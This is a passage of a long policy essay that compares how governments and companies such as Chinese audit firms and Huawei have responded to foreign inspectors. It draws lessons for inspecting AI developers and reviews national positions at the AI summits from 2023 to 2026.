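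China's conduct in the test ban talks is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to inspection. In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Gallagher (2019) showed that Chinese negotiators had accepted both an international monitoring system and on-site inspections. Gallagher disputed the view, often held by Americans, that China is reluctant to disclose military information because of a cultural bias towards secrecy. The negotiators disagreed with the Americans mainly about who would control the evidence. The United States had advanced intelligence satellites, while China and most other countries would depend on the international system. China argued unsuccessfully for adding satellites to that system. It also wanted inspections to require broad support in the treaty's executive council, and the final text requires 30 of the council's 51 votes.

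China has since built monitoring stations for the test ban, and its State Council Information Office said that China has always kept its promise not to test. In 2020, the US State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site but did not establish that China had conducted a prohibited explosion. On-site inspections might help settle such a dispute, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

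China has a longer record with chemical inspections. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, which China's State Council Information Office described as more than any other member. These figures mostly reflect the size of China's chemical industry, because countries with more declared plants receive more inspections. Still, foreign inspectors have repeatedly entered Chinese factories under a treaty that China helped negotiate.

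The convention also serves China's interests by obliging Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its troops left in China after the Second World War. No member has ever used the convention's most demanding provision, which lets one member request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, so inspections in China have not tested it.

China was also the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002. The IAEA developed this agreement after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. In countries without nuclear weapons, it gives inspectors more information and access to places the government has not declared as nuclear sites. China's version is much narrower and mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so treating it as equivalent to Sweden's would greatly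 exaggerate China's openness.

The case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, suggests that the identity of the inspector matters too. In 1993 the United States said the ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it and eventually let Saudi officials inspect the cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts present as advisers. The inspectors found no such chemicals. China had let Americans see the cargo, but not as the official inspectors. The United States didn't apologise, which is unlikely to have encouraged China to accept another such inspection.

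China has refused to negotiate nuclear weapons limits with the United States and Russia. In 2025 its foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. In March 2026 DiNanno told the US Senate that China had declined talks on reductions, according to Report's *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno* (2026). However, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis when he was at Shenzhen, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

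Gallagher offered a more precise cultural explanation than secrecy, arguing that Chinese officials care more about whether the United States regards China as an enemy or a partner than about how many weapons the United States has and where. They therefore value declarations of intent, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which many American officials consider almost worthless. Chinese experts accept verification as part of a binding treaty but may reject disclosing the same information when Washington requests it as a separate gesture of openness.

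This fits China's acceptance of chemical inspections and its resistance to American requests for information about its nuclear forces. It fits the three-way talks less well, because a new treaty could be binding and include verification. China's stated reason for objecting to those talks is that its arsenal is smaller than the other two. Britain and France have given similar reasons for staying out of American–Russian reductions, though they belong to the alliance that China criticises. We can therefore predict, without appealing to Chinese culture, that a country with a few hundred warheads will ask those with thousands to go first.

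### Does China's smaller arsenal explain its secrecy?

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argued that China had developed its own tradition of arms control as the weaker party in its nuclear relationship with the United States. This tradition puts building military capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals and keeps a high level of secrecy. On this account, secrecy could be both a habit of thought and a sensible response to weakness.

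Keeping missile locations secret matters more to a country with a small arsenal. Suppose an attacker can destroy, on average, 90% of the missiles whose positions it knows and none of the others. A country with 20 missiles would have two left if the attacker knew where they all were, and 11 if it knew where half of them were. A country with 1,000 missiles would still have 100 left even if the attacker knew every position. An inspection that revealed locations could therefore leave the smaller country unable to retaliate, while the larger one still could.

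This explanation predicts that China will hide weapons that must survive an attack but let inspectors into sites where secrecy offers no such protection. That fits well with China's secrecy about its missile bases and its openness about its chemical factories. The explanation also predicts that China will become more open as its arsenal grows, which its self-image as a defensive power gives no reason to expect.

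So far there is little sign of this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 290 warheads in 2019. Its estimate for January 2026 was about 620, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Yet in the 2025 policy paper, China still described its arsenal as the minimum that national security required. It also insisted that each country should decide for itself how much to disclose, and that openness about intentions mattered most.

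This doesn't refute the explanation, because China still has only about an eighth as many warheads as the United States. A better test may come if China catches up by 2030, as Trump predicted in 2025. Analysts should say beforehand how large the arsenal would have to be for continued secrecy to count against the explanation.

Military weakness alone does not easily explain why states are secretive about their weapons. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States in the early 1970s but did not agree to inspections on its territory until 1986. Britain and France have far fewer warheads than either, yet for years they published ceilings or totals for their stockpiles, and they had no reason to fear an American attack. Weakness therefore seems to encourage secrecy mainly when a country also fears the stronger side.

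China's military growth is also a problem for cultural explanations. Gallagher had attributed China's small arsenal in 2019 to a belief that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack or coercion. Officials repeated that belief while the arsenal grew rapidly. Johnston, the scholar who had measured China's strategic culture most carefully, had been more cautious and did not rely on it alone to forecast China's nuclear policy. In his 1996 article *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, he judged that China could technically expand its nuclear forces by about two to three times. Whether it did would depend on trends in doctrine, economic and technological resources, arms control commitments, and US decisions.

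### India's refusals and acceptances

Non-alignment may not explain India's refusal to join the NPT. Indian officials did object in terms that fit that tradition, calling the treaty discriminatory because only countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them. But China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. A government with no non-aligned tradition might also have refused to forgo nuclear weapons in these circumstances.

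Sethi (2019), in *Nuclear Arms Control and the Global Order*, described how the two reasons worked together. India had hoped the NPT would eventually lead all countries, including China, to disarm. That hope ended in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely without conditions. Around the same time, India faced growing pressure to join the test ban as a state without nuclear weapons. It felt compelled to demonstrate its nuclear capability and did so with a series of tests in 1998.

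India's refusal to join the test ban is more revealing, because the treaty prohibited nuclear explosions by all countries. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had called for a halt to testing in 1954, and India co-sponsored a United Nations resolution for a test ban in 1993. In 1996, however, it blocked agreement on the treaty text in Geneva. Indian diplomats objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and let advanced nuclear powers keep improving their weapons by other means. By then, India had conducted one test and the five recognised nuclear powers had conducted more than 2,000.

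In 1992, India declared jointly with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. The next year it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits them for every member. In 1997, once it was a party to the convention, it admitted to a stockpile of more than 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors monitored the destruction, which India finished in 2009, within an extended deadline. The United States and Russia, whose stockpiles were far larger, both missed their final deadline of 2012. India complied with the treaty even though its 1992 declaration had been false.

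Specialists have described Indian strategic culture in ways that suggest different attitudes to arms control. In *India's Strategic Culture*, written for the Pentagon project on comparative cultures, Jones (2006) wrote that Indian leaders considered their country's high status self-evident, tended to resist deadlines, and easily saw compromise as defeat. In *Nuclear Weapons and Indian Strategic Culture*, Basrur (2001) found persistent restraint and a positive attitude to arms control. India's refusal to join the test ban fits Jones's description, and its destruction of chemical weapons fits Basrur's. Jones warned that the traits he listed were loose influences and "not tight predictors of behavior".

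In 2008 India accepted permanent IAEA inspection of 14 of its 22 power reactors, as part of an agreement to separate its civilian nuclear programme from its military one. In return, the countries that control most nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that had not accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. India could then import reactors and uranium. It badly needed the uranium because fuel shortages had kept its power stations well below capacity. The other eight reactors and the weapons sites stayed closed to inspectors.

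Communist parties that had backed the government without joining it withdrew their support over the deal, partly because they thought it would tie India to Washington. The government then survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. A few defections could have changed the result, so a forecaster who knew that India valued non-alignment would still have needed to know how legislators would vote.

### Does equal treatment explain India's record better?

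Equal treatment explains well why India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but not the NPT. Both treaties would have deprived India of a weapon, but only the chemical treaty deprived everyone else of it too. However, the weapons also differed in importance to India, which could give up mustard gas without much fear, whereas its leaders considered a nuclear deterrent increasingly necessary.

India's decisions on the test ban and the 2008 deal fit its material interests better than a demand for equal duties. It rejected the test ban, which imposed equal duties, but would have prevented tests India wanted to conduct. It accepted the 2008 deal, which provided fuel without exposing its weapons, even though the duties were unequal. The five recognised powers can choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and later withdraw them, while India's commitment was meant to last.

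An analyst can always find a meaning of "equal" that fits a state's decision, because the word can refer to equal duties, equal capabilities or equal status. Defenders of equal treatment could argue that a test ban isn't equal when some countries have already finished testing. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but it gives the wrong forecast for China, which accepted the same ban after far fewer tests than the United States. They could also say that the 2008 deal, despite its unequal terms, brought India closer to equal status by recognising it as a responsible nuclear power, which might well have mattered to Indian leaders.

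Governments also apply the principle selectively. According to Sethi, India could gain most from nuclear arms control with China, but China refuses to do anything that might make India's weapons appear legitimate. China thus declines to treat the weaker India as an equal, even though it objects when a stronger country asks it to negotiate on unfair terms.

Khan (2010), in *The Politics of Southern Asian Ballistic Missiles*, set out to explain the region's arms race through the strategic cultures of China, India and Pakistan, and concluded that the main obstacles to mutual restraint were overlapping fears and unresolved disputes. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, but neither lets the other inspect the sites. Each has much the same reason to fear how the other would use what it learned from inspections, although India helped found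 the Non-Aligned Movement and Pakistan spent the early Cold War in American-led alliances.

### Sweden, Switzerland and Brazil

Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral during the Cold War, considered building nuclear weapons. In 1958 the Swiss government argued that its tradition of armed self-defence required the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones. Sweden's military leaders made a similar case. Neutrality was an argument for nuclear weapons because a neutral country had no ally to protect it.

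Yet Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and Switzerland in 1969. Both opened their nuclear industries to IAEA inspectors and later accepted the Additional Protocol in full. By the time they signed the NPT, the cost of a bomb, the needs of their conventional forces and, in Sweden, strong public opposition had made nuclear weapons much less attractive. Neither country demanded the same rights as the five nuclear powers. Switzerland ratified the treaty only in 1977, two years after West Germany and Italy, so it may have cared more about whether its neighbours would be bound by the same rules.

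Brazil's record is closer to what equal treatment would predict. Brazil and Argentina ran secretive nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Brazil thus opened its sites to its main regional rival, which one might expect a defensive tradition to prevent.

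Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 but has resisted the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy stated that it would accept no further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its technology. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende uranium plant behind panels, saying that it had to prevent copying, and the IAEA eventually settled for a restricted view. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil's objection to unequal rules may be sincere and also help it keep its secrets.

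### The prediction that survives

The cases allow a rough comparison of two forecasting rules. One predicts that a state will accept inspection when it would have the same formal duties as comparable states. The other predicts that it will accept when inspection, or the underlying treaty, would make the government give up little that it wanted to keep.

| Country and arrangement | Same formal duties as comparable states? | Large cost to something the government wanted to keep? | Outcome |
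|---|---|---|---|
| China, NPT | Yes, as a recognised nuclear power | No | Joined |
| China, test ban | Yes | No, it had just finished a series of tests | Signed, not ratified |
| China, chemical weapons | Yes | No | Accepted inspection |
| China, three-way nuclear limits | Yes, but with unequal arsenals | Yes, secrecy and room to expand | Refused talks |
| India, NPT | No | Yes, a nuclear option | Refused |
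| India, test ban | Yes, but after unequal testing | Yes, future tests | Refused |
| India, chemical weapons | Yes | No, a stockpile of limited value | Accepted inspection and destruction |
| India, civilian reactors | No | No, military sites stayed closed | Accepted inspection |
| Sweden and Switzerland, NPT | Yes, compared with other non-nuclear states | No, interest in a bomb had faded | Joined |
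| Brazil, inspection with Argentina | Yes | No | Accepted inspection |
| Brazil, Additional Protocol | No | Yes, enrichment and submarine technology | Refused |

Always forecasting acceptance would be right in seven of the eleven rows. Forecasts based on whether duties were equal would be right in eight, and forecasts based on whether the government would have to give up something it wanted to keep would be right in all eleven. That perfect score is suspect because it is much easier to judge what a government wanted to keep after seeing what it gave up. Someone who had discovered India's secret chemical stockpile in 1992 might reasonably have predicted that India would refuse to destroy it. The rows were also not chosen at random, and several involve the same government.

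Defensive and non-aligned traditions add little to a forecast of whether a government will accept inspection, but they may be more useful for predicting the terms it will accept. China allowed an inspection of the *Yinhe* under Saudi authority, and Brazil accepted inspectors from a rival that had to admit Brazilian inspectors in return. A narrower prediction is that if two proposals give inspectors the same access and protect the same secrets, governments with these traditions will prefer the one that imposes mutual duties and is run by a body in which they have an equal say.

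That preference would have to be stronger in countries with these traditions than in countries without them, and the existing record can't establish that it is. In 1987, American officials also lost their enthusiasm for inspections at almost any site once the Soviet Union wanted the same access. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that China and India both declined to endorse a 2024 blueprint for military AI that 63 countries supported, but refusing to endorse general principles doesn't show which inspectors a government would admit. A fair test would offer governments with and without these traditions the same inspection under different authorities. If they all responded to the change of authority in much the same way, even the narrower prediction would fail.

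## What have private companies done when foreign inspectors asked for access?

Private companies have mostly let foreign inspectors in when refusing would have shut them out of a market and they could still protect their most valuable secrets. Nationality has been a poor predictor of whether they agreed. American chemical manufacturers campaigned for a treaty that would send international inspectors into their plants, while American drug companies opposed a similar proposal for theirs. Accounting firms in China withheld records from American regulators for years. During the same period Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, paid for a centre in England where British specialists examined its software.

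AI developers are more like these companies than like the missile forces that arms control inspectors visit. They have customers, competitors and trade secrets, and can usually leave a foreign market if its conditions become too burdensome.

### American chemical and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial factories because many ordinary chemicals can also go into weapons. Some inks, for example, contain thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

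American strategic culture gave reasons to expect both support for this treaty and resistance to it. American presidents had long demanded inspections in arms control, but many Americans disliked giving international bodies authority on American soil. Neither fact would have led a forecaster to expect chemical companies and drug companies to behave differently from each other.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of US capacity for basic chemicals. It had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The Federation also reported that one of the association's executives remarked in March 1997 that senators always seemed surprised to find the industry's representative in favour.

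The association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that chemical companies had at first shared many of the treaty critics' worries, especially about proprietary information. They then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly in practice, according to testimony in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Under the final rules, routine visits to plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals last no more than 24 hours. Companies can also withhold confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

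The treaty required members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the American chemical industry exported about $60 billion worth of goods a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter in which Webber warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the United States did not join. In terms of the earlier inequality, accepting inspection protected these sales, and the rules the industry had helped write reduced the expected loss from leaked secrets.

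The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add them, and the draft came to include routine visits to laboratories and factories that members had declared. The main American drug industry association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed these visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific accusations, with strict safeguards. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

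The same drug industry association had supported the chemical treaty, as had the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which had more than 650 member companies and affiliated organisations. Many of the same companies had backed a treaty that provided for foreign inspectors, so general hostility to such inspectors can't explain the drug companies' position.

Trade secrets were harder to protect in a biological inspection than in a chemical one. A drug company may spend years developing a microorganism that produces a medicine efficiently, and a visitor could carry away living cells on a swab, which a competitor could then grow. A sample from a chemical plant usually reveals what the plant makes, but much less about the catalysts, temperatures and pressures that make production profitable.

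Inspectors would also have found biological violations harder to detect than chemical ones. A substantial chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, which leaves residues and purchase records. Someone with a small vial of bacteria can grow a dangerous quantity in ordinary fermentation tanks, then sterilise the equipment as drug factories do between batches. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put confidential business information at risk. Drug companies would have borne much of that risk, even though the inspections would have proved little. The draft also lacked trade penalties for non-members comparable to those in the chemical treaty.

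It is hard to say how much the drug companies influenced the American decision. The government had its own secrets to protect, including research on defences against biological weapons that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. That research included work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb. European governments supported the protocol even though European biotechnology associations had raised some of the same objections as their American counterparts. The companies' views seem to have depended mainly on their line of business, but governments gave those views different weight. Culture or domestic politics could therefore partly explain what the governments decided.

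### The limits Congress set

The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but Congress restricted how it would work in the United States. A 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. Under the same law, inspectors can't send samples to laboratories abroad, and the government has to obtain a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to let them in. International inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because the government was late in passing the necessary law and regulations.

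A forecast based on an American attachment to sovereignty is more accurate here than it was for the chemical companies. It fits the restrictions well, although it would not have predicted that the United States would join. Party politics may explain the restrictions equally well. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican who strongly opposed the treaty, chaired the committee that handled it. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, and the senators' shared nationality does not explain that split.

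An AI treaty could end up with similar restrictions. Developers might help draft workable rules, and legislators could then add a veto letting the government keep inspectors out of any data centre it chose.

AI inspections could resemble either chemical or biological inspections, depending on what inspectors examined. Counting chips is comparatively close to chemical inspection, because a large training run needs a lot of equipment and electricity, and an inspector can count machines without learning how the developer trains its models. A model's numerical parameters are more like a drug company's bacteria, since anyone who copies them has the product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer tests that let outsiders question a model without being able to copy it.

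The chemical industry also set a useful precedent by helping write the inspection rules, though companies that write their own rules may make them too easy to satisfy. AI developers currently lack the commercial reason that chemical companies had to support a treaty, because no international agreement restricts sales by AI developers in countries that stay out.

### Chinese auditors and American inspectors

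American regulators tried for more than a decade to inspect accounting firms in China. They succeeded within two years of a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which record what the auditors checked and what evidence they found.

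In 2009, China's securities regulator issued rules requiring foreign regulators either to let Chinese authorities lead any inspection in the country or to rely on Chinese inspection results. Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, described what followed. A 2013 memorandum allowed U.S. and Chinese regulators to exchange information for enforcement cases but did not settle the dispute over inspections. A 2016 pilot inspection of one accounting firm failed because Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and blacked out parts of others, saying they might contain sensitive information or state secrets. In December 2019, China amended its Securities Law to reassert that foreign regulators could not investigate directly in China and that nobody could give them securities documents without the Chinese regulator's consent.

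The accounting firms had little choice. National Law Review pointed out that they were reluctant to hand documents to foreign regulators because they could face criminal charges under China's State Secrets Law. Their refusals are therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials wanted than of what the firms would have done without that legal threat.

China kept out American audit inspectors from the PCAOB every year from 2009 to 2021, as its concern for sovereignty would predict. Several European governments closely allied with the United States also kept them out for years, partly because of their own confidentiality and data protection laws. France did not reach an agreement with the PCAOB until 2013, and Belgium held out until 2021.

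In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect because foreign authorities had obstructed it for three years in a row. A year later the PCAOB made its first formal finding of obstruction, which covered registered accounting firms headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined global market value of about $1.9 trillion. The first trading bans could have come in 2024.

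China's securities regulator began helping with the PCAOB's requests for documents in April 2022, before the two sides signed an agreement on August 26. According to Lee, a Chinese official then said that audit work papers generally don't contain state secrets. Six years earlier, Chinese authorities had cited possible state secrets in such papers as a reason to withhold them. China's strategic culture had presumably not changed much, but the consequences of refusal had become far more serious. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) judged that the law had probably prompted the agreement.

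### What the inspectors got

The two governments did not publish the agreement, and they described it differently. The table compares their descriptions with what the inspectors later reported in the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022).

| Issue | American description | Chinese description | What the PCAOB reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB decides alone | Both sides communicate thoroughly when planning | The PCAOB chose without Chinese input |
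| Work papers | Inspectors see everything, with some sensitive data on a view-only basis | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and pass them on | Inspectors saw complete papers, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines for sending copies |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to all staff on the selected audits | Chinese officials take part and assist | Chinese authorities arranged every interview the inspectors requested |

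More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland Chinese firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously put off limits, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. The inspectors began with five audits and added three more during the visit, which made it harder for anyone to prepare the files in advance. They added one of the three because a firm had disclosed new information on the first day.

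On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access, and it withdrew its earlier finding of obstruction. Both governments could reasonably say that their description had been accurate, because the inspectors got the papers and witnesses they wanted, but Chinese authorities provided them. China's regulator also described the agreement as reciprocal, with provisions equally binding on both sides, according to China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*. This is only weak support for the narrower idea that a country's traditions affect the terms on which it accepts inspection, because many governments want a part in foreign inspections on their territory.

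Inspectors with full access found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four from PricewaterhouseCoopers, Steinhardt (2023) reported in *PCAOB Inspections Find Deficiencies in China and Hong Kong Audits*. Such deficiencies mean that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB said the preliminary results resembled those of other first inspections around the world. In November 2023 it fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

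Some companies left American exchanges before the inspectors could examine their audits. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life Insurance, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee thought this likely meant that Beijing considered the security risks of sharing data greater than the benefits of an American listing. The companies cited small trading volumes in New York and the cost of the paperwork. Both explanations may be correct, since a company that gained little from its American listing would need only a modest security concern to leave.

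Their departure is an example of the selection effect. The finding of full access covered auditors whose clients had stayed, after some of the clients with the most sensitive information had already decided to leave. However, the PCAOB's choice of other large state-owned enterprises suggests that China had not removed every sensitive company from the inspectors' reach.

### Has China kept the agreement?

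The PCAOB had made no new finding of obstruction by December 2025, when its web page still listed none in effect. Congress had also strengthened the threat in December 2022 by shortening the period before a trading ban from three years to two. China has therefore built its good record under a credible penalty, and nobody knows whether it would keep admitting inspectors without one.

American officials have become more doubtful. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that new members of the PCAOB would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai, four years after the first inspections in Hong Kong, and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查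 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that it was the first such visit by a head of the board since the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

This precedent would apply to AI only if Chinese developers risked losing a market they could not easily replace. The American threat worked because many Chinese companies wanted access to American investors and Congress had set a deadline. A developer that sells mainly in China would have much less to lose. The departures from New York also suggest that a developer with military customers might give up a foreign market to avoid inspection.

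The PCAOB's method may be easier to reproduce than its leverage. It inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit, so its staff can learn whether an audit was careful without entering an oil refinery or a bank. Foreign officials could similarly examine the records of the private evaluators that some AI developers already use. They would learn less than they would inside the laboratory, but would also have less opportunity to copy a model.

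### Huawei's code in Britain

Huawei became a major supplier to British telephone networks after winning a contract with BT in 2005. British officials worried that its equipment might contain weaknesses that China could use for spying or sabotage. In November 2010, under arrangements with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, to examine its products. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

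Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei appeared to be policing itself. The government responded in 2014 with an oversight board led by British cyber security officials, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* covers a review in which the auditors found no major concern.

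Huawei gave foreign specialists access to its source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is made. A forecaster who expected Chinese secrecy to extend to Chinese companies would have predicted a refusal. Beijing allowed this access while it was stopping accountants from giving papers to American regulators. The two cases probably differed because Huawei could use British approval to win customers elsewhere, and because its code was less likely than the accounts of state-owned companies to reveal government secrets.

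The findings became steadily less favourable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations and that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. Two years later the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. It did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In one product the specialists found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption software package, in four versions. Having so many copies makes it hard to know whether a security fault has been fixed everywhere.

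For several years, the centre also could not reliably confirm that the source code it had reviewed matched the software running on Huawei's equipment, because Huawei's process for converting source code into the file that runs on the equipment was too inconsistent. According to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, a later report still found "no overall improvement" over three years in the quality of Huawei's engineering and security, despite considerable progress in some areas.

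### Why access did not save Huawei's place in the network

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, but nothing in their core. The government had read the critical reports by then and still thought it could manage the risk. In May the United States restricted Huawei's use of chips made with American technology. British security officials expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar components and doubted they could vouch for the result. In July the government banned telephone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

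The centre's work couldn't remove the doubts behind this decision. Its staff could look for faults in existing code but not promise that Huawei would have reliable chips the following year or that Beijing would never order the company to help its intelligence services. The Trump administration and a group of Conservative members of Parliament had also been pressing for a ban.

Britain's close alliance with the United States could have suggested that a ban on Huawei was possible, but American sanctions were a much better guide to when Britain would impose one. Britain had the same alliance in 2005, when Huawei won its first large contract, and in January 2020, when the government let it stay. Australia, which belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain, had kept Huawei out of its 5G networks since 2018.

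This case is the closest of the three to AI because the inspectors were examining complicated software that its maker kept changing. A foreign evaluator of AI would likewise need to know that the model she tested was the one customers used. She could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters during the test and compare it with that of the version on sale. This would reveal a substitution, but not a harmful ability that the tests had missed. Similarly, the Huawei specialists found a lot of careless engineering, but anything a hostile government had carefully hidden would have been much harder to find.

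Huawei's experience also gives developers a reason to refuse. The oversight board publicly criticised its software year after year, while its rivals Ericsson and Nokia faced no such reports, and Huawei lost the market anyway. A foreign AI developer that expects the same treatment would see little benefit in admitting inspectors, whatever its own government thought of them. It might be more willing if the host government said beforehand which test results would be sufficient for approval and how long the approval would last.

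## Have governments' positions on international AI agreements followed their strategic cultures?

Governments' positions on international AI agreements have changed too quickly since 2023 to follow from their strategic cultures alone. The United States and Britain signed the first major declaration on the risks of advanced AI, then declined to sign the statement from a similar summit fifteen months later. China did not join an agreement in 2024 but signed the next two.

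These agreements came from a series of AI summits, and none of them gave foreigners a right to examine anything. Governments therefore gave up little by signing, and a signature is weak evidence of whether a government would admit an inspector. The table shows how five governments responded to the main text of each summit (for Seoul, the ministers' statement).

| Government | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
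|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

If a lasting national trait drove these decisions, governments should usually have made the same choice from one summit to the next. Predicting that each government would do what it had done at the previous summit would have been correct for 9 of the 15 decisions after Bletchley, while predicting that every government would sign every text would have been correct for 12. This test is crude because the texts differed, and a government with fixed beliefs could reasonably sign one and refuse another.

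### Two refusals in Paris

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited these dangers. The Paris statement covered more topics, including access to AI, jobs and energy use, but said much less about catastrophic risks. About 60 countries and organisations signed it.

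The American refusal has an obvious political explanation. Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused for almost the opposite reason, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Recording both refusals as wariness of international rules would therefore misread the British one.

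A shared culture doesn't explain why Britain and the United States both refused to sign. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have a similar political inheritance and belong to the same intelligence alliance, and all three signed. Britain also has a long habit of staying close to Washington, which one could reasonably call part of its strategic culture. Critics suspected that this was the real reason it refused, although British officials denied it. The habit might have helped predict Britain's decision, but only once the American decision was known.

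American policy towards the United Nations changed in the same way. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A defender of strategic culture could plausibly reply that the United States has long had both an internationalist tradition and one that guards its sovereignty, and that elections decide which prevails. This resembles Johnston's finding that China has several strategic cultures. But a forecaster would then have to predict the election, and after it she could rely on the new president's speeches instead of the traditions.

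Culture might still limit what a country will consider, whoever leads it. Neither Biden nor Trump offered foreign inspectors access to American AI laboratories. No other government with a frontier developer had offered this either by December 2026, so countries do not differ on this point in a way that culture could explain.

### Why did India leave out frontier AI?

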